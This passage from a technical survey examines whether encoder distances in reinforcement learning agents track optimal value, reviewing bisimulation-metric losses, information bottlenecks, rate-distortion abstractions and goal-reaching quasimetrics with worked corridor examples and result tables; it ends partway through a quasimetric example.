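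Their agent moves on a 3 × 3 grid by going forward or rotating, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the centre. Each observation also includes an irrelevant feature with five possible values, so each underlying state appears in five versions that should have the same code. The researchers trained two-layer DQNs and computed the Pearson correlation between Euclidean distances in the hidden layer and three other distances: the bisimulation metric, the largest difference in immediate reward over actions, and the Q\* distance.

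In a network with 50 hidden units, learning went through three overlapping phases. At first, the hidden layer separated states by immediate reward. DQN computes its training targets with a second copy of the network, which was updated every 50 episodes in this case. Until the first update, the targets contained no useful information about later rewards. After that update, states two steps from the reward formed their own group, the correlation with immediate reward fell, and the match to the bisimulation metric rose but never reached 1. In the last phase, the correlation with the Q\* distance increased in steps and ended near 1 as the agent settled on the optimal policy, while the match to the bisimulation metric declined.

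This is the best evidence so far that ordinary end-to-end training can produce value geometry. The test used Q\* as its reference instead of the agent's own estimates, and included all pairs of states. It also shows that the match doesn't require a narrow bottleneck, because a layer of 50 units feeding two action values leaves dozens of directions that need not affect the output. Training could have encoded the irrelevant feature in those directions but apparently didn't. However, the environment is tiny and has only one reward. Albers found comparable learning phases on a larger grid, an 8 × 8 version of the FrozenLake task, and a corridor where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, but these are all much simpler than a video game.

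Albers and colleagues varied the size of the hidden layer and considered only sizes at which the agent learned the optimal policy in at least one of five runs. The following correlations with layer size are from runs in which the irrelevant feature was encoded as five separate inputs.

| Measure | Correlation with hidden-layer size |
|---|---|
| Match to Q\* at the end of training | −0.199 |
| Highest match to the bisimulation metric during training | −0.118 |
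| Match to the bisimulation metric at the end of training | 0.272 |

Narrower layers therefore ended up slightly closer to Q\* and slightly further from the bisimulation metric. Albers and colleagues explain that a small layer has to arrange states by Q-value for the output layer to compute the right values, while a large layer allows other arrangements. That is plausible, but the effect is weak. The correlation is −0.199, so a straight-line relationship with layer size accounts for about 4% of the variation in the match to Q\*. Some of the effect may also follow from the arithmetic behind the 1/√k formula. Once the agent's estimates are close to Q\*, each useful direction makes up a larger share of the distance in a narrow layer than in a wide one, even if training doesn't organise the other directions.

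The input encoding also mattered. Albers and colleagues encoded the irrelevant feature in three ways, and some put the five versions of a situation much further apart than others. When the versions started far apart, large networks brought their codes together less. A wide layer can learn correct values without removing the unhelpful distances in the input.

They then added an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective for the hidden layer, to make the distance between each pair of states' codes match the exact bisimulation metric multiplied by a constant. They moved each code towards or away from every other code by half the error in their distance, and trained the network to output the resulting positions. In a network with 10 hidden units, the final correlation with the bisimulation metric was 0.98 with the auxiliary loss and 0.11 without it.

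Matching this metric more closely helped in some tests and hurt in others. When the researchers drew new values of the irrelevant feature from a somewhat wider range than in training, networks with the auxiliary loss generally chose the best action more often. These networks did worse when the range was hundreds of times wider. They also did worse on large ranges if the hidden layer had 65 units. This was apparently because the researchers phased out the auxiliary loss during training, and the larger network then began to separate the five versions again.

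The failure at extreme values supports matching Q\* rather than bisimulation distances. In an exact Q\* geometry for this grid, the average distance between states is 0.175 if they share a best action and 0.333 if they don't. In an exact bisimulation geometry, those distances are 0.141 and 0.144, so a code shifted by an extreme value of the irrelevant feature is more likely to land among states that need a different action.

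Albers and colleagues froze the hidden layers, reset the output layer and retrained it on the grid with altered transitions. Errors in the new Q-values were smaller for layers that matched the old Q\* less closely, and also for layers that matched the bisimulation metric more closely. The auxiliary loss helped at all sizes except the smallest. Part of this pattern arises because larger layers are more flexible, but the pattern also agrees with the earlier maze experiments, in which encoders specialised to one value function transferred worse to other goals.

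### A noisy channel

Instead of shortening the code, a designer can add noise to it and penalise the encoder for the information that gets through. The principle behind this is the information bottleneck, which Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, write as

$$\min_{\text{encoder}}\;\beta\,I(X;Z)-I(Z;Y)$$

X is the input, Z is the code, and Y is the target that Z should help predict. I is mutual information, and a larger β means more compression. The encoder should discard any detail of X if the penalty for encoding it outweighs the information it adds about Y.

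Which details are useless depends on Y. In the corridor, if Y is the best action, the encoder can merge cells 1 and 2, where the agent should step right, and separately merge cells 4 and 5, where it should step left. If Y is the optimal value, it can merge cell 1 with cell 5 and cell 2 with cell 4. The geometry an information bottleneck produces therefore also depends on Y, and training an encoder to predict actions does not require it to keep values.

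Neither version sets the distances between the remaining codes, because stretching the codes and their noise together leaves mutual information unchanged.

The version that people actually train is less free. Exact mutual information is impractical to compute for large inputs, so, as Echchahed and Castro explain, the variational information bottleneck approximates it. In its usual form, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a noise level σ for each number in the code, and the penalty measures how far the result is from a standard normal distribution:

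$$\tfrac12\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\right)$$

The μ² term acts like the earlier penalty on the size of the codes. If a number in the code doesn't help predict Y, the loss is lowest when that number has a mean of 0 and a noise level of 1 in every state, so it adds nothing to the distance between the means for different states. The noise also sets a scale for distance, because a head can't reliably distinguish two codes whose means are much closer than σ.

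Combined with a squared-error loss on value, this creates some pressure towards value geometry. Confusing two states with values 0.9 and 1 adds little to the loss, while confusing either with a state of value 0 adds a lot, so large differences in value need more separation. This is a reasonable argument for the noisy bottleneck, but it assumes a critic with its own code, accurate targets and a fairly simple head. Training an actor on the same code would again separate cells 2 and 4.

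Good performance does not show that compression preserved the optimal values either. Gu and colleagues study robots with a hidden property, such as an unknown load, that is fixed within each episode. An encoder compresses the first few steps into a code, and the policy acts on the code and the current state. They call the code weakly control-sufficient if some policy using it achieves the best possible return. They call it strongly control-sufficient if the optimal Q-value given the code equals the true optimal Q-value for every load that could produce that code.

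The difference matters whenever two loads call for the same actions. Suppose a robot can expect a return of 10 with a light load and 6 with a heavy one, and should move the same way with both. Giving both loads the same code loses no return, but if the loads are equally common, the best value estimate from that code is the average, 8. The latent distance between the two cases is 0 even though their values differ by 4. Gu and colleagues prove that under the weak condition, the Q-values are averages of this kind.

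They also state a theorem that a policy can achieve the best return only if the code keeps everything the episode reveals about the hidden property. The two loads seem to be a counterexample, since merging them discards information without changing any action. Even the strong condition only requires states with different Q-values to have different codes, and does not constrain how far apart those codes are.

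Bottlenecks with the same purpose can have opposite effects on performance, depending on how they compress. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares two on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The first passes on only a small number of visual vectors, using the robot's instruction to choose what they contain, and raised average success from 83.2% to 97.0%. The second, a variational bottleneck on each vector, lowered success whether or not the policy also had the first. The improvement can't be attributed to the size limit alone, because the first bottleneck also adapts what it keeps to the instruction. The comparison measures task success, not distances between representations.

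### A finite set of codes

A third option is to limit the encoder to a finite list of codes. States that share a code are at distance 0 from each other, so the encoder must discard all differences between them. The distance between two different codes may have no meaning, because "code 3" and "code 7" are labels. If the network assigns them vectors, the heads can adapt to almost any arrangement. Echchahed and Castro describe REPDIB, a method that combines discrete codes with the information bottleneck to filter out irrelevant noise and improves exploration and performance in simulated control.

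Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, gives a way to choose which situations to group together. The designer defines a distortion, which measures how bad it is to confuse any two situations, and then looks for the code that uses the least information for a given average distortion. The distortion can be a behavioural metric or a value distance, so the designer can build the desired geometry directly into the bottleneck.

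The choice of metric matters once there are fewer codes than states. Suppose the corridor's five cells have to share four codes. If value distance measures distortion, cells 2 and 4 can share a code with no distortion, as can cells 1 and 5. Under the ordinary bisimulation metric, the merger with the least distortion is between the goal and one of the outer cells, at a distance of 0.9. Their optimal values are 0 and 0.9, so the code would merge two states with very different values while separating states with equal values.

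Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, reduces this problem by compressing pairs of states and actions. Stepping right from cell 2 and stepping left from cell 4 both reach the goal, so they can share a code. His objective is

$$\min\;I(\bar S;S)+\lambda\,I(\bar A;S,A\mid\bar S)+\beta\,\bar\Delta$$

Here S and A are the original states and actions, and S̄ and Ā are their codes. The first two terms measure the information kept about states and actions, and Δ̄ is the average distortion. The code becomes finer as β increases.

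Rosas proves a bound on the worst error in value when an agent plans with the codes:

$$\lVert V_{\text{code}}-V^*\rVert_\infty\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\text{learning error}+\text{abstraction error}\big)$$

Learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem. Abstraction error is the worst expected distance between a state and the states that the code could stand for. The formula suggests starting with a coarse code and refining it once the learning error has fallen to the level of the abstraction error. If both errors are small, the formula also guarantees that states with the same code have similar optimal values, although it multiplies the errors by 10 at γ = 0.9. It gives no lower limit on the value difference between states with different codes.

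He tested the method on three small tasks with exact models. The table shows how many distinctions each kind of code keeps, as a share of all state-action pairs. His code was taken at the first point where its policy performed optimally.

| Task | State-action pairs | Exact bisimulation | MDP homomorphism | Rosas's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (navigation) | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
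| Taxi (collecting a passenger) | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey (finding a key) | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact bisimulation merges nothing here, and the rate-distortion codes are much smaller than either exact method allows. Rosas explains that bisimulation keeps all information about value, whereas his criterion permits errors that may not matter for the optimal policy. The codes can therefore reach optimal performance while losing differences in V\*.

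### Encoders trained before the policy

An encoder can also learn separately from the policy, without reward. The reinforcement learning loss then cannot reshape the representation's geometry, which depends instead on the encoder's training objective.

McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, compared this approach with end-to-end training on a simulated robot arm that has to pick up an object. They trained a variational autoencoder on 10,000 images from random behaviour. The autoencoder compresses each image into a noisy code and reconstructs the image from that code, so it is an information bottleneck whose target is the image itself. They then trained one group of policies on these codes and another end-to-end from pixels.

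With the object in a fixed place, the policies using codes were nearly perfect after 10,000 episodes, while those learning from pixels succeeded about 20% of the time. With the object placed at random, the success rates were nearly 40% with codes and close to zero with pixels.

McInroe and colleagues also examined the geometry of the policies' internal representations. They recorded the 64 numbers that feed the actor and critic heads during three successful episodes, reduced them to three dimensions with principal component analysis, and coloured each point by reward. In trained policies, whether they received pixels or the autoencoder's codes, states with similar rewards were close together. The policies that received codes showed this pattern before any policy training, under four weight initialization methods, while untrained policies that received pixels did not. In the task with random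 placement, the pixel policy's representations collapsed to a single point early in training, and the policy never recovered.

They conclude that a well-organised representation is a prerequisite for learning to act. The collapsed network fits this conclusion, since a policy that receives the same vector in every state can't tell states apart. The evidence for value geometry is weaker. The plots are coloured by immediate reward, which in this task rises as the gripper approaches the object, and they include no reference critic or correlation. An encoder that has never received a reward can't have learned which situations are valuable. It probably kept the arm's position because that is visible in the image, and position correlates with reward in this task. States from the same moment in an episode would also look alike, so these plots need the controls for time and visual similarity described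 earlier.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost et al., 2026) studies models that predict the next latent state. DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder pretrained on general images, while LeWM trains its encoder and predictor together. For pairs of held-out images, the paper correlates latent distance with the distance between physical task states, such as an object's position and orientation, but not with value.

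| Task | Encoder trained jointly (LeWM) | Frozen encoder (DINO-WM) |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a block) | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Reacher (simulated arm) | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Two-Room (navigation) | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze (navigation) | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The frozen encoder matched task distance better than the jointly trained one in four of the five tasks, although probes could recover most of the task state from both. The two models differ in architecture, size and training data, so freezing may not be the reason. The joint training also optimized prediction rather than reward.

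Hu and colleagues explain the gap with what they call metric leverage. A direction's average contribution to squared latent distance is twice the variance of the codes along it, so a direction with little variance has little effect on Euclidean distance, even though a probe can amplify it. LeWM's training includes a term that encourages equal variance in every direction, to stop the codes from collapsing. If two of 192 equal, independent directions held the agent's position, squared latent distance would correlate with squared true distance at only √(2/192), or about 0.10. The measured correlations in the navigation tasks are higher, so the real codes aren't that evenly spread.

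The checkpoints that Singh compared on TwoRoom show a similar pattern. Fewer effective dimensions went with latent distances that tracked true distance more closely, as the dilution argument predicts. All the checkpoints had 192-dimensional codes. One used about 19 effective dimensions, and its latent distances had a rank correlation of 0.85 with true distance. Another used about 68, and its correlation was 0.45. However, the checkpoints also differed in their inputs and action format, and each came from a single training run.

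*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) states what distances would need to satisfy for latent distance to stand in for task distance d:

$$\underline\kappa\,d(s,t)\le\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(t)\rVert_2\le\overline\kappa\,d(s,t)$$

for two positive constants and all relevant pairs of states. It is an assumption there and not a consequence of freezing the encoder. If d is value distance, the upper bound is especially demanding, because it forces equally good states to have identical codes.

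An encoder that is fixed before any reward is observed can meet such a condition for value only if the reward happens to suit it. In the corridor, for example, the reward suits the position code when the goal is at the end but not when it is in the middle.

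## Can an encoder be trained so that distance reflects behaviour?

The most direct way to control latent distances is to add a loss that depends on them. Albers and colleagues did this on a small grid, where they could compute the exact bisimulation metric. In larger environments, the agent has to estimate the target distances from its own experience.

The usual recipe takes two transitions from stored experience, estimates from their rewards and next states how far apart the starting states should be, and penalises the difference between that target and the current latent distance:

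$$\mathcal{L}=\Big(d_{\text{latent}}(s,t)-\big[\lvert r_s-r_t\rvert+\gamma\,D(s',t')\big]\Big)^2$$

Here r_s and r_t are the two rewards, and D estimates the distance between the two next states. The target in square brackets is a sampled version of the policy-dependent bisimulation metric. D is computed from the encoder's codes, so the encoder learns partly from its own current distances, much as temporal-difference learning trains value estimates on other value estimates.

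### One update in the corridor

This example uses the position code for the five-cell corridor, with the goal in cell 3 and γ = 0.9. In the first transition, the agent steps right from cell 1 to cell 2 and earns 0. In the second, it steps right from cell 2 into the goal and earns 1.

The starting cells have codes (1, 0) and (2, 0), so their latent distance is 1. The next states have codes (2, 0) and (3, 0), also 1 apart. The target is therefore |0 − 1| + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the loss is (1 − 1.9)² = 0.81.

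Training treats the target as a constant and changes only the starting codes. If we move the codes directly, with a step size of 0.1, the first number for cell 1 falls from 1 to 0.82 and the first number for cell 2 rises from 2 to 2.18. The latent distance between the cells grows from 1 to 1.36. But their V\* values differ by only 0.1, so the update makes the latent distance a worse match for the difference in value.

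Another pair improves. Under an optimal policy, the target for cells 2 and 4 is 0, so the loss pulls their codes together.

If the agent always acts optimally, an encoder can meet every target exactly by placing the cells on a line, with the outer cells at −0.9, the goal at 0 and the inner cells at 1. Over the ten pairs of cells, the correlation between distance on this line and value distance is −0.13. So even perfect training on this loss wouldn't make encoded distance match value distance in the corridor.

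### Five versions of the recipe

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced the version that most later work builds on, deep bisimulation for control (DBC). It draws a batch of transitions and pairs each one with a transition from a shuffled copy of the batch. A learned model predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next code, with mean μ and covariance Σ. DBC compares two such predictions with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which has a simple formula for Gaussians:

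$$W_2^2=\lVert\mu_s-\mu_t\rVert_2^2+\lVert\Sigma_s^{1/2}-\Sigma_t^{1/2}\rVert_F^2$$

The last term is the sum of squared differences between the entries of the two matrix square roots. The critic's loss also trains the encoder, so the metric isn't the only influence on its codes.

In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared DBC with four later methods. They describe all five as attempts to learn an isometric embedding, an encoder that makes the latent distance between any two observations equal a chosen behavioural distance. The table follows their account of the released code, which sometimes differs from what the papers describe.

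| Method | Difference in reward | Difference in next states | Latent distance | Control on the codes or target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBC | Huber distance | W₂ between predicted distributions | Huber distance | None |
| DBC-normed | Huber distance | Distance between predictions of a deterministic model | Huber distance | Maximum code length |
| MICo | Absolute difference | Latent distance between observed next states | Angle plus average squared length | Target from an older copy of the network |
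| SimSR | Absolute difference | Latent distance between next codes sampled from a model | One minus the cosine | All codes have length 1 |
| RAP | Difference corrected for variance | As in DBC | As in MICo | None |

The Huber distance replaces a small difference with half its square and subtracts ½ from a large one. A difference of 0.1 becomes 0.005 and a difference of 2 becomes 1.5, which distorts the proportions of the metric.

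RAP corrects an error that comes from comparing single sampled rewards. As the earlier example showed, rewards that are 0 or 1 with equal probability in both states differ by ½ on average, although their means are equal. RAP uses the identity

$$\big(\mathbb{E}r_s-\mathbb{E}r_t\big)^2=\mathbb{E}(r_s-r_t)^2-\mathrm{Var}(r_s)-\mathrm{Var}(r_t)$$

In this case the right-hand side is ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0, as it should be. A learned model supplies the variances.

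The choice of latent distance also limits what an encoder can match. MICo uses

$$\frac{\lVert\phi(s)\rVert_2^2+\lVert\phi(t)\rVert_2^2}{2}+\beta\,\theta(s,t)$$

where θ is the angle between the codes and β is usually 0.1. The lengths allow a state to have a positive distance from itself, as MICo requires in random environments. In the corridor, though, every self-distance under an optimal policy is 0, so the codes would have to shrink to almost nothing. The angle could then contribute at most 0.1π, or 0.31, although cells 1 and 2 should be 1.9 apart.

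SimSR's distance can't exceed 2, while the metric in Luo and colleagues' control tasks could in principle reach 100 or more. Encoders trained this way may still rank pairs correctly, but their distances can't equal the metric.

### When the codes collapse or explode

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, identified two ways in which DBC can fail. The first is collapse, where the encoder gives all states nearly the same code. With a weight of γ on next states, no two states can be farther apart in the policy-dependent metric than

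$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,t}\lvert R^\pi(s)-R^\pi(t)\rvert$$

If the agent hasn't found any reward, this limit is 0. In the corridor, with exact updates and no reward, 50 passes at γ = 0.9 would shrink every distance to at most about 0.5% of the largest initial one. The actor then receives almost the same input everywhere, which makes the reward harder to find.

The collapsed codes match the value of the current policy. A policy that never earns reward has V^π = 0 in every state, so all value distances are 0 too. But V\* still differs between states, and the encoder has lost the information needed to tell those states apart.

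The second failure is explosion, where the codes grow without limit. Nothing in the original loss keeps the model's predicted next codes within the range of real ones. If the model predicts codes that are too far apart, the target grows, the encoder spreads its codes to match, and the next target can be even larger. DBC also measures latent distance by adding up absolute differences but uses Euclidean distance inside the Wasserstein term. Two 50-number codes that differ by 0.1 in every number are 5 apart under the first measure and 0.71 under the second. Existing proofs that the metric exists and is unique don't cover this combination of distances.

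Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent explosion by limiting the length of the codes. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the metric can't exceed 100, so they cap the length at 50. They add two things to counter collapse. The first is an intrinsic reward for transitions that the model predicts badly, which gives the agent a signal before it finds the real reward. The second is training the encoder so that the action between two successive states can be predicted from their codes, which is impossible if the codes are identical. Their method solved control tasks with distractions where earlier methods failed.

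These remedies keep the codes usable but change what the distances mean. Adding an intrinsic reward separates states by how surprising their consequences are as well as by task reward. Predicting actions preserves what the agent controls but can leave out things that matter for value, as Rakelly's traffic-light example showed.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also got surprisingly strong results with a weight c on next states below γ. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that

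$$\lvert V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(t)\rvert\le d(s,t)+\frac{2(\gamma-c)}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}$$

With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the last term is 180, but no two values can differ by more than 100. The bound then places no useful limit on value, so good returns aren't evidence that the metric constrains it.

A more recent remedy, from *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, replaces the observed rewards in the target with predictions. A model predicts the discounted reward from the next several steps as a Gaussian distribution with a minimum spread. Two samples from it almost always differ, so the average target stays above 0 even where the agent has found no reward. The method explored better than recent alternatives on simulated robot-arm tasks and mazes.

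However, the guaranteed separation comes from noise. Two samples for the same state also differ, so the noise can keep the average distance above 0 without showing which states belong far apart. The predicted means are more informative because they cover several steps of reward, which brings the first term of the target closer to a difference in value.

### Targets that depend on the policy

The target distance changes whenever the policy does. The DBC paper proves that the metric converges to that of an optimal policy if the policy keeps improving and, among other assumptions, each update of the metric is exact. In practice, the agent updates the encoder, policy and model together, each imperfectly. Luo and colleagues point out that the stored transitions come from older policies, so their rewards may not match those the current policy would receive.

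The policy-dependent metric can give misleading distances even when the policy is optimal. Suppose the agent sees the same situation against either a red or a blue background. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other gives 10/9 on the next step, which are equally good, as with states A and B in the earlier example. An optimal policy could choose the first action on red and the second on blue. The metric would then put the two views 2 apart, although only the background differs.

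Luo and colleagues give a general version of this counterexample. The original bisimulation metric avoids the problem because it compares the same action in both views, but its maximum over all actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous. All five methods in the table therefore follow a policy.

### How much does the metric loss add?

Researchers often justify these losses by saying that they filter out distractions. Zhang and colleagues found that DBC was substantially more robust to moving video backgrounds than methods that reconstruct images or use contrastive losses. But agents usually combine a metric loss with several other losses, so a higher return doesn't show which loss helped.

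Luo and colleagues tried to separate these effects in 370 task configurations from the DeepMind Control suite, a collection of simulated robots and simple physical systems.

| Input and test | Configurations |
|---|---|
| State measurements plus random noise | 200 |
| State measurements mixed with the noise by a random matrix | 30 |
| Images, tested with the same kind of backgrounds as in training | 84 |
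| Images, tested with a different set of backgrounds | 56 |

They compared the five methods with two baselines that have no metric loss. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains the encoder only through reinforcement learning. DeepMDP adds one loss for predicting the next reward and another for predicting the next code (self-prediction).

SimSR did best on most tasks with state measurements, and RAP on most tasks with images. DBC consistently did worst, while SAC and DeepMDP were competitive. But RAP's success isn't good evidence for metric learning. Luo and colleagues used its released settings, which set β to one millionth, and they note that this almost disables the metric loss.

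Layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales the numbers in each code, explained much of SimSR's lead over DeepMDP. The table shows both methods' published returns, averaged over six tasks with state measurements and the strongest noise. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Method | Metric loss | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
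| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP has no metric loss, but with layer normalisation it matched SimSR. SimSR performed worse when its self-prediction loss no longer trained the encoder.

To examine the representations directly, the researchers defined a denoising factor. For each observation, they generated others with the same task state but different noise, and also sampled unrelated observations. If Pos is the average latent distance to the first group and Neg the average distance to the second, then

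$$\text{denoising factor}=\frac{\text{Neg}-\text{Pos}}{\text{Neg}+\text{Pos}}$$

An encoder with Pos = 1 and Neg = 4 scores 0.6. An encoder that removes the noise completely but still separates different task states scores 1.

The score also depends on which observations the policy encounters. Luo and colleagues therefore used an "isolated setting", in which a SAC agent collected the data and a second encoder, trained on that data, played no part in choosing actions. They could then train this encoder on the metric loss alone, on self-prediction alone, or on both.

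The metric losses removed some noise on their own, but less than self-prediction did. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not improve results further. Layer normalisation raised scores substantially for encoders trained with self-prediction, but only modestly for those trained on metric losses.

This is strong evidence that metric losses add little denoising in these tasks, but only indirect evidence about whether latent distances match differences in value. Two views of the same task state have equal values, so any latent distance between them is a mismatch. The denoising factor measures how well an encoder keeps those pairs close together, but it doesn't test whether states with slightly different values are closer together than states with very different values.

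The position code shows that an encoder can filter out noise without making latent distance reflect value distance. If we add a random background to the corridor and the encoder ignores it, the denoising factor is 1, even though the correlation between latent distance and value distance is −0.46. Shuffling the codes among the five cells would not change the denoising factor, as long as the agent visits each cell equally often.

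The study has other limits. It used Euclidean distance for every denoising factor, including those of MICo and RAP, whose losses train a different distance. It left the intrinsic reward and action prediction out of DBC-normed to isolate the metric loss, so it didn't test those remedies for collapse. All the tasks were continuous control, with SAC as the base algorithm.

Results on Atari are more favourable. Castro and colleagues added the MICo loss to five types of agent, including DQN and Rainbow, and improved their overall performance across 60 games with five seeds each. The games had no added distractions, so the benefit may not depend on denoising. On 12 image-based control tasks, SAC with the MICo loss did best, but replacing DBC's metric loss with MICo's only brought DBC up to the level of plain SAC. These experiments measured returns, so they don't show whether MICo made distances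 between representations match differences in value more closely.

### Revised targets

The 2025 revision of the metric by Zhang and colleagues, which compares individual actions before averaging, also learns how much weight to give rewards and next states. For a pair of state-action codes, the target is

$$(1-c)\,\lvert r_s-r_t\rvert+c\,D(s',t')$$

Training adjusts the encoder to fit this target, and then adjusts c to bring the target closer to the encoder's current distances. Suppose the rewards differ by 1, the next states are 0.2 apart, and the current distance is 0.4. Setting c to 0.75 makes the target 0.4, so the loss for this pair falls to zero even though the codes haven't changed. A single c can't do this for every pair, but since changing c can lower the loss, a falling loss no longer shows that the encoder is approaching a fixed metric.

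Zhang and colleagues added their revision to MICo and SimSR and tested it on nine control tasks, with three seeds each, and on three robot-arm tasks. They report significantly higher returns than the original versions, though this is again evidence only about returns.

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) starts with a world model, a network that predicts how the latent state will change. It trains a second encoder on the world model's codes so that distances in the resulting smaller space approximate the policy-dependent metric, and the agent plans in that space. This may remove irrelevant visual detail from the distances used for planning, but the metric still measures differences in reward at each step rather than differences in V\*.

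A target built from reward also ties the representation to one task. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) tested encoders trained with a bisimulation loss in a two-dimensional maze with five extra dimensions of noise. It concludes that these encoders mainly capture what the reward depends on, and can miss other features the agent needs for control if the reward isn't informative enough. They are better suited to a known, fixed reward than to pretraining for unknown tasks. An encoder that matched V\* perfectly would have the same limitation.

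### Using value as the target

A loss can use value directly if the aim is to match value. Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026) did this for whole policies instead of states in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*. Their encoder takes a set of states and actions from one run of a policy and produces a single code for the policy's behaviour. A decoder reproduces the behaviour from the code.

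They order the codes by return, the total discounted reward from a run. For runs i and j with codes z and returns R, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_2)}{\sum_{l:\,\lvert R_i-R_l\rvert\ge\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert}\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_l\rVert_2)}$$

The sum includes j and every run whose return differs from i's by at least as much as j's does. Suppose run A has a return of 10, B has 12 and C has 20. If A's code is 3 away from B's and 1 away from C's, the loss for A and B is 2.13. If we swap those distances, it falls to 0.13. The loss is therefore lower when runs with closer returns have closer codes, but it doesn't require distances to be proportional to differences in return.

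The experiments used simulated robots with several rewards, such as one for speed and one for saving energy. A linear model predicted normalised returns from the codes of unseen policies with a mean squared error of 0.201, compared with 0.850 when the codes came from a variational autoencoder trained without the ranking loss.

Li and colleagues then searched the latent space for policies with a chosen speed return that also met an energy limit. According to the learned value predictors, the search found a code that met both requirements in 98 of 100 trials with the full method, compared with 11 with the plain autoencoder. When the researchers ran the decoded policies, the speed return missed its target by an average of 11.7% with the full method and 40.8% with the plain autoencoder.

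Like the chess encoder trained on Stockfish's win probabilities, this one needed value labels during training. Its results are good evidence that a ranking loss can organise a latent space by value well enough to search it. But the returns come from the policies being compared, most of which aren't optimal, so the distances don't track V\*. The loss also orders the codes in a separate space for each reward. In the shared space, that order holds only along certain directions, so the full Euclidean distance between two policies can include differences that don't affect a given return.

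## Can latent distance to a goal stand in for optimal value?

Value is easiest to match when it is already a distance. Suppose an agent has to reach a given goal and pays 1 for every step on the way. If its actions have predictable results and it doesn't discount later costs, its optimal value is minus the number of steps on the shortest route, as *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) sets out:

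$$V^*(s,g)=-d^*(s,g)$$

Here d\*(s, g) is the number of steps from state s to goal g. If the latent distance between every pair of states equals this step count, a single encoder gives the optimal value of every state for every goal.

In the position code for the five-cell corridor, distance to the goal can stand in for optimal value because it equals the number of steps to the goal. For example, cell 1 is three steps from cell 4, and their codes, (1, 0) and (4, 0), are 3 apart. Distance and step count match for all 25 combinations of start and goal, even though distances between cells in this code didn't track differences in value when the goal was in cell 3.

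### How this differs from matching value differences

Until now, latent distance had to match the difference between two states' values under one reward. Here one of the two states is the goal, and the other state's value is the negative of its latent distance to the goal. With the goal in cell 3, cells 1 and 5 are equally good because both are two steps away, but their codes are 4 apart. Cell 5 is therefore not among cell 1's nearest neighbours, so finding equally good states requires comparing their distances to the goal's code.

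The two kinds of match are still related. A detour through a third state t can't be shorter than the shortest route, so

$$d^*(s,g)\le d^*(s,t)+d^*(t,g)$$

The length of the shortest path between states obeys the triangle inequality, so if the agent can reverse every step, two states k steps apart differ in optimal value by at most k for any goal. They differ by exactly k when one of them is the goal. The number of steps between two states is therefore the largest difference between their optimal values over all goals. States with close codes have similar values for every goal, but two states can have similar values for one goal and still have distant codes.

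### Training an encoder on step counts

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, train such an encoder from logs of past behaviour, without any rewards. They estimate value as

$$V(s,g)=-\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(g)\rVert_2$$

and take the goals from states in the logs. For a step from s to s′, the error is

$$\delta=-1+\gamma\bar V(s',g)-V(s,g)$$

where V̄ comes from an older copy of the network. The loss is τδ² if δ is positive and (1 − τ)δ² if it is negative. With τ = 0.95, steps that turn out better than the estimate count 19 times as much as steps that turn out worse, so the estimate moves towards the best outcome in the data instead of the average. This technique comes from an algorithm called implicit Q-learning.

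Park and colleagues acknowledge that the match can only be approximate. Some environments have no exact Euclidean code, even when every step is reversible. If a junction has three dead ends, each one step away, then any two dead ends are two steps apart. The junction's code would have to lie halfway between each pair, which is impossible for three different points. Discounting also distorts long distances. At γ = 0.99, a goal 100 steps away has a discounted distance of 63, and a goal 200 steps away has a discounted distance of 87.

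### One-way routes

Euclidean distance is also the same in both directions, but the number of steps between two states may not be. Take three states with one-way moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Going from A to B takes one step, but going back takes two. The symmetric distance that minimizes squared error is 1.5 for every pair. If C is the goal, A and B appear equally far from it, although A is two steps away and B only one. An agent in A can't tell from these distances that moving to B brings it closer to the goal.

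A quasi-distance, or quasimetric, can differ by direction. It is never negative, it is 0 from a state to itself, and it obeys the triangle inequality. One way to compute it from two codes x and y is

$$q(x,y)=\max_k\max(0,\;x_k-y_k)$$

Let each state's code list its number of steps to A, B and C.

| State | Code |
|---|---|
| A | (0, 1, 2) |
| B | (2, 0, 1) |
| C | (1, 2, 0) |

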